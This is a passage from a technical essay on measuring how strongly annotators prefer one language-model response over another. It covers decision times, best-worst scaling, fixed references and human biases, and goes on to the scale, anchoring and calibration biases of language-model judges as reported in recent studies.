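| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the decision time halves. Decision times could therefore distinguish between strong preferences, where choice frequencies are least informative. Sawarni and colleagues show that using decision times can greatly reduce the data needed, but their experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images.

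When annotators compare texts, they probably spend most of the recorded time reading. At 250 words a minute, an extra 50 words take 12 seconds, which could easily hide a difference in decision time. In MultiPref, the typical correlation between an annotator's times and text length was 0.47. A strong negative correlation between time and agreement would mean that people decide faster when the preference is clear, but over the whole dataset it was only −0.05. It was −0.08 when times were compared only within each annotator, and −0.05 when texts were also grouped by length.

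Part of the problem is that MultiPref's times include time spent writing justifications and answering other questions. A simpler task might give better results, but many other things affect how long people take. Kaufmann and colleagues list tiredness, boredom, experience, caution and pay, and note that people sometimes deliberate longer because they value both options highly. Reading speed also varies widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One unusually fast annotator was a professional reader.

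*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators tend to skip the later part of a response, especially one they reject. A quick decision could therefore mean that the response was plainly bad or that the annotator missed an error near the end. The same study found that re-reading was associated with more agreement between annotators, while longer reading paths that looped back were associated with less, so extra time can reflect either care or doubt.

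People reject an obvious typo faster than a subtle medical error, so even a perfect measure of decision time could rank the typo as the more serious error. Choice frequencies can produce the same ranking.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the two middle items unknown. An item's score is the share of times annotators chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst, so it runs from −1 to 1.

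*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving the same total number of labels under each method. The researchers repeatedly split each method's labels into random halves and checked whether both halves ranked the terms in the same order.

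| Terms | Reliability, best-worst scaling | Reliability, rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% of the labels that the rating scale needed. The advantage was largest for complicated phrases, so it may extend to model responses, though these are far longer than any phrase in the study.

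Reliability here means reproducing an order, so the result doesn't show that the scores have the right ratios. The scores also depend on which other responses are in the set. If an annotator picks the best and worst of four nearly identical poems, the winner gets the same score as a safe medical answer that beats three dangerous ones. When each set contains responses to only one prompt, the method can rank those responses, but its scores can't be compared across prompts.

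A developer could apply best-worst scaling to differences between responses by showing annotators four pairs of responses, each pair from a different prompt, and asking which improvement matters most and which matters least. The two answers would settle five of the six comparisons among the four improvements. But the scores would still have a ceiling, since an improvement that always wins gets a score of 1 whether it is slightly or vastly more important than the rest. Using the comparisons to train a reward model would be better than treating the scores as strengths.

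### Fixed references

Annotators could compare each improvement with the same reference, such as correcting a wrong date in a history answer, instead of comparing improvements with each other. The reference would serve as a modulus, but annotators would only have to say whether each improvement matters more or less than correcting the date, not how many times more or less.

A single reference divides improvements into two groups, but several references can place them more precisely. Suppose there are seven, ordered from least to most important. The annotator first compares the new improvement with the fourth. If the improvement matters more, she compares it with the sixth, and otherwise with the second. Three comparisons place it in one of eight intervals. The developer could estimate the ratios between the references once, using lotteries or a fixed budget, and then use those ratios for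 the whole dataset.

There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, the rating scale had example words at both ends and in the middle, but when workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different answer 37% of the time, changing it by 1.27 points on average. So fixed examples alone don't make ratings stable. Direct comparisons with a reference may be more stable, since the annotator doesn't have to decide where an item falls between two examples, but this is an inference.

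People may also value the reference differently. Suppose a corrected date is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and both value a clearer explanation at 5. Ana will say the explanation matters less than the date, and Ben will say it matters more. Because Ben cares little about dates, all his other preferences will look strong. Using several kinds of reference, such as a factual error, a safety problem and a stylistic flaw, would keep one unusual opinion from changing someone's whole scale.

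### Which biases remain?

| Method | Scope insensitivity | Scale-use heterogeneity | Anchoring on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two preferences | can still reverse the order | removed | removed |
| Ranking by stated strength | remains | removed if each group has one annotator | remains |
| Ranking by response time | not addressed | speed matters less if each group has one annotator | removed |
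| Best-worst scaling | can still reverse the order | removed | removed |
| Fixed references | can still put an item on the wrong rung | reduced, but people may value the references differently | removed |

Comparisons remove the effect of differences in how people use a rating scale, because shifting or stretching a person's ratings doesn't change their order. People can still differ in how readily they say they can't tell, and in how consistently they choose.

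Order can also affect comparisons made without numbers. With two pairs on the screen, an annotator may favour the first pair or the one she read last. A developer can randomize which pair comes first and which response comes first within each pair, giving eight possible arrangements. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a stricter precaution for language models, presenting every pair in both orders and with four different wordings. That would be expensive with people, but a developer could do it for a small sample to measure the effect.

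Comparisons reduce the effects of context only if the pairs come from different prompts. An annotator who compares two improvements to a poem never considers whether either matters as much as correcting a medication dose. Comparing a better poem with a corrected dose encourages joint evaluation, which led people to give more weight to serious harm in the studies of jurors and public projects.

Scope insensitivity is the hardest bias to remove. People will probably recognise that nine wrong charges on an invoice are worse than one. The difficulty comes when number and severity point in opposite directions. Suppose one invoice contains twelve errors of \$5 each, and another a single error of \$40. The first does more harm, at \$60. But if an annotator's concern grows with the number of errors at an elasticity of 0.22, as in the drinking water study, the twelve errors will feel like

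$$5 \times 12^{0.22} \approx 8.6$$

and she will say that the \$40 error matters more. Other annotators with the same bias will agree with her, so collecting more comparisons won't help. Showing the total overcharge next to each invoice might, because she would no longer have to combine number and severity herself.

### Labels and reading time

A dataset of 60,000 preferences allows about 1.8 billion comparisons of strength between two preferences. Chittepu and colleagues used 120,000, and in their smaller experiments a few comparisons per preference were enough. But the 120,000 comparisons are in addition to the 60,000 binary choices, so a developer who used human labels would need three times as many judgements as for plain DPO.

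The amount of reading would increase even more, because each comparison contains two prompts and four responses. Annotators would read each pair once for the original choice and, on average, four more times for the comparisons. In the study of 450-word stories, the median time was 5.2 minutes per pair. At that pace, the binary choices would take 5,200 hours and the comparisons another 20,800. Most responses are shorter than those stories, and answering one question is quicker than giving six ratings, but the comparisons would still take about four times as long as the binary choices if annotators reread everything in full.

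Best-worst scaling requires less reading per comparison. An annotator who sees four pairs at once reads eight responses and settles five comparisons, or 1.6 responses per comparison instead of four. However, four prompts and eight long responses may be too much to keep in mind, and annotators who already skip the ends of responses might skip more. Fixed references need even less reading, because annotators learn the references once and then read only the new pair.

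The option that adds the least work may be to ask annotators, after each ordinary choice, whether this difference matters more than the one in the previous pair. An annotator who judges 100 pairs would then provide 99 comparisons with almost no new reading, provided the previous pair stays visible. That is about one comparison per preference, the same ratio that improved the correlation with score gaps in Chittepu and colleagues' smaller experiment. The developer should shuffle the prompts so that neighbouring pairs come from different kinds of task.

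## Does it help to let a language model give the grades?

A language model can read four responses in seconds, so reading time is much less of an obstacle to comparisons across prompts than it is for people. Developers already get many of their grades from language models, including the scores in UltraFeedback. Researchers call a model that grades responses a judge.

If one language model grades a whole dataset, differences between annotators disappear. The model can also grade each item in a fresh prompt, so earlier items can't influence it. But its biases affect every label, and collecting more labels from it won't average them out.

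Most published experiments used judges that newer models have replaced, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Llama 3 models, so the sizes of the effects may be out of date.

### One judge, one scale

The level of the scores depends heavily on which model gives them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Scores also shifted, by up to 133 points, in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company.

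A judge's harshness shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it cancels when the same judge scores both responses to a prompt. It distorts the comparison if a developer upgrades the judge halfway through and compares a new score with an old one. Sunkavalli found that regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

If an automated judge stretches or compresses the grading scale, the distortion doesn't cancel out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares automated judges with people on six traits of writing, including grammar and cohesion. When the human label was one level higher, the judges' grades were only 0.14 to 0.54 levels higher on average. Between two human raters, the figure was 0.44 to 0.54. Random error also lowers these figures, which is why even people fall well short of 1. Compressing every trait equally would only change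 the unit, but if a judge compresses grammar more than cohesion, training will undervalue improvements in grammar.

### Scores that bunch together

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 prompts and then grade its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave 78.9% of them the top mark. Many probably deserved it, since over half the prompts were maths, science or programming problems with checkable answers. But it also gave its answers to the open-ended prompts in Arena-Hard an average of 97.4% of the maximum, which leaves little room to rate one good answer above another.

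Language models often give tied scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the preferred response a higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B did so 16.9% of the time. A developer who trains on the gaps between such scores would record many real preferences as having no strength.

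Judges don't always cluster their grades at the top of the scale. In the study of writing traits, human raters put 25.4% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of five judges put more than 9.3% of its grades for any trait in those levels. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. Trained reward models can have similar problems. *RewardVerse* (2026) examined six video reward models and found that most gave scores that fell in a narrow range or were clearly shifted from human ratings.

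Adding more grades to a scale may not help. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) describes a nine-level severity scale for errors, from 0 to 4 in half points. The human rater used the half-point levels less often than the whole-point levels, and the model judges used them even less.

### The numbers and labels on the scale

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 12 other scales and converted all the scores to percentages. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 moved the score by more than 10 percentage points for 24.2% of answers to prompts with explicit instructions. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–5 scale could explain differences of up to 10 points, but not larger ones. Some of the changes may come from ordinary variation between runs.

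Unusual scales had a much larger effect. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0, which is 80% of the way up, in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have given a round number near the top instead of the actual maximum. Developers are unlikely to choose this scale, but the result shows that a judge's grade isn't necessarily a fixed assessment of quality converted to the scale in the prompt.

Better models generally gave more consistent scores. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, scores moved by more than 10 points in 12.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

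A model's grades also depend on how the grading criteria are laid out. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted with the order of the criteria and with the labels for the grades, such as numbers, letters or Roman numerals. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a grade's position in the list biased six judges on four datasets. Its method grades each response several times, with every grade appearing equally often in each position, and averages over the positions. This would be practical for a model, though tedious for a person.

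### Earlier and suggested scores

Anchoring affects language models that grade text, as well as people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts presented the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. These prompts lowered the average score from every model except Llama-3.1-8B, including by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

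They then tested two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summary. The last column shows how much the score rose for each extra point in the earlier score, a slope comparable to the anchoring index $\lambda$.

| Instruction | No earlier score | With earlier score | Shift | Pull of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
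| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the judge's score, but the judge still gave a lower score whenever the prompt included an earlier score. The researchers added the word "revision" and the attempt number at the same time, so these may have contributed to the drop. If the judge used the earlier score as evidence, that would also be some reason for a lower score.

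When strength of preference is the difference between two grades, a constant shift caused by showing the model an earlier score cancels out if both responses come with one. If only one does, that response loses about half a point for a reason unrelated to its quality. Developers can avoid this by leaving earlier scores out of the prompt. This is harder with human annotators, who may remember scores they have already seen.

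### Do judges respond to how much is at stake?

The clearest evidence on scope comes from models' ratings of money rather than of responses. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power, which is the scope elasticity. It was between 0.01 and 0.37 for nine models that rated one amount at a time.

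Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in other ways. The last column, calculated from the elasticities, shows how many times higher the rating would be for £12 than for £0.20, an amount 60 times smaller.

| How the model saw the amounts | Elasticity | Rating for £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.9 to 2.3 times |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
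| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

The same model's ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money when it saw the amounts together. Feelings about money may really grow more slowly than the amount, but that can't explain this change. If seeing items together has the same effect on grading, a developer could ask a judge to grade dozens of improvements from different prompts at once, which would be too many for most annotators. The judge might spread its grades over the available range in each batch regardless of how large the improvements are, so every batch should include the same few reference improvements.

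Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, ran economists' own tests on six models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a stated annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised voting yes in all 600 first-round votes, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of economic theory that the researchers could score, including the scope tests.

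Passing still required very little response to size. These are the estimated values of improving water quality by one level, with averages from the original human survey for comparison:

| | Local watershed | Equally large watershed elsewhere | Whole region, about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

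Extending the improvement from the local watershed to the whole region added $308 to Claude Sonnet 5's stated value, less than the model's value for one distant watershed alone. Diminishing value or a limited budget could explain this, as they could in the human surveys. But these results give no reason to think that newer models' stated values are close to proportional.

Studies suggest that model judges also differ from people in which errors they treat as serious. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, 25 people and several models rated image descriptions that each contained one error, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much lower the raters scored the first error than the second when they saw only text.

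| Errors compared | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender, wrong type of clothing | 33.7 | 16.9 | 24.0 |
| Wrong gender, wrong colour | 12.8 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| Wrong colour, wrong age | 12.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

No single multiplier would make either model's gaps match the human ones. Doubling GPT-4o's gaps would roughly correct the first row but not the third, where its gap is almost zero.

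Judges may also miss errors. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage with four. In another passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only two errors, fewer than the passage contained, even though the prompt had suggested five.

However, a weak response to errors is sometimes correct. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system that was supposed to ignore spelling, and misspellings had no noticeable effect until more than 30% of characters were wrong. Earlier studies found that misspellings greatly affected human raters' scores.

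None of these studies varied the number of equally harmful errors in a response and measured how strongly a judge preferred one response to another. The test with overcharged invoices would be even cheaper to run on model judges than on people.

### Agreement with people on close and contested cases

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected unusually detailed human grades for responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and another 25 gave a graded comparison for each of 500 pairs. The paper compares the average human grades with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models, including GPT-4o. The scores from the 56 language models were based on the probability each model assigned to the response.

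The correlations with human grades fell substantially when the responses were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems are poorly calibrated in such cases. They argue that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally on average, so training favours one for no good reason.

That may be right, but part of the fall is a statistical effect. Suppose the average human grades and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the judge's grades and the human averages is then 0.71. If we keep only responses of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the human grades halves, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the judge is as accurate as before. Average grades for contested responses also tend to vary less, because widely scattered ratings tend to average out near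 the middle of the scale. The contested sets of single responses were also small, with 15 to 120 in each. A better test would compare the size of the judges' errors on close and clear cases.

Differences in scale use don't explain all the disagreement between language-model judges and people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a statistical model to separate the quality of 1,600 summaries from the habits of their raters. The quality estimates from people and from the language-model judges still correlated at only 0.37.

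### Predicting what share of people would agree

A judge could instead predict how people's opinions divide. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to state the share of people who would prefer response B to response A. One of their methods needs only a single choice per pair. If the model states a share $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the label favours B and 0 otherwise, the reward is

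$$R = 1-(p-y)^2$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A model that outputs 1 gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that outputs 0.7 gets 0.79, the highest possible average. Training therefore favours the true share, even though no label contains it.

Training on many prompts with one label each worked better than training on fewer prompts with more labels each. With Gemma-2-9B, 50,000 prompts with one label each gave a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. This supports the argument that a model can learn choice frequencies from single choices by generalizing across similar pairs. Training also made Qwen-2.5-7B much less sensitive to the order of the responses. In 90% of cases, it gave the same verdict after the responses were swapped, up from 50% before training.

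However, the training labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. The trained Gemma model matched the majority choice of three human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This check did not test whether the predicted shares were right.

Even a perfectly predicted share isn't strength of preference, since nearly everyone rejects a typo. A share also hides how much each side cares. If 80% of people prefer A with a strength of 1 and 20% prefer B with a strength of 10, the average favours B by

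$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

A judge that correctly gave 80% for A would lead the developer to the response with less total value. An even split is just as ambiguous, because it could mean nobody cares or two groups strongly disagree. Jiang and colleagues' graded comparisons could separate these cases, because annotators marked each preference as strong or weak.

### Human grades as the standard

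Developers usually train judges on human grades or check them against human grades, so the judges' grades can carry the same biases. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders and found that the scores of 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher. Correlation doesn't detect whether a judge scores consistently higher or lower than people do, or uses a wider or narrower range. Halving all of a judge's scores, for example, would leave the correlation unchanged. A stricter measure of agreement reduced the number of top judges to 27.

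Scoring a model judge on how exactly it matches people's grades can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose annotators' grades rise with the harm an error does at an elasticity of 0.22, the figure found in the drinking water study. A judge with the same elasticity would match them perfectly, while one whose grades were proportional to the harm would look badly calibrated. Checking grades against known quantities, such as the total overcharge on an invoice, avoids this problem, but few prompts have an answer whose value anyone can calculate.

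Using a language model as a judge reduces the number of human grades a developer needs. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove. With so few items, a developer could have several people compare improvements across prompts, which would be too slow for a whole dataset.
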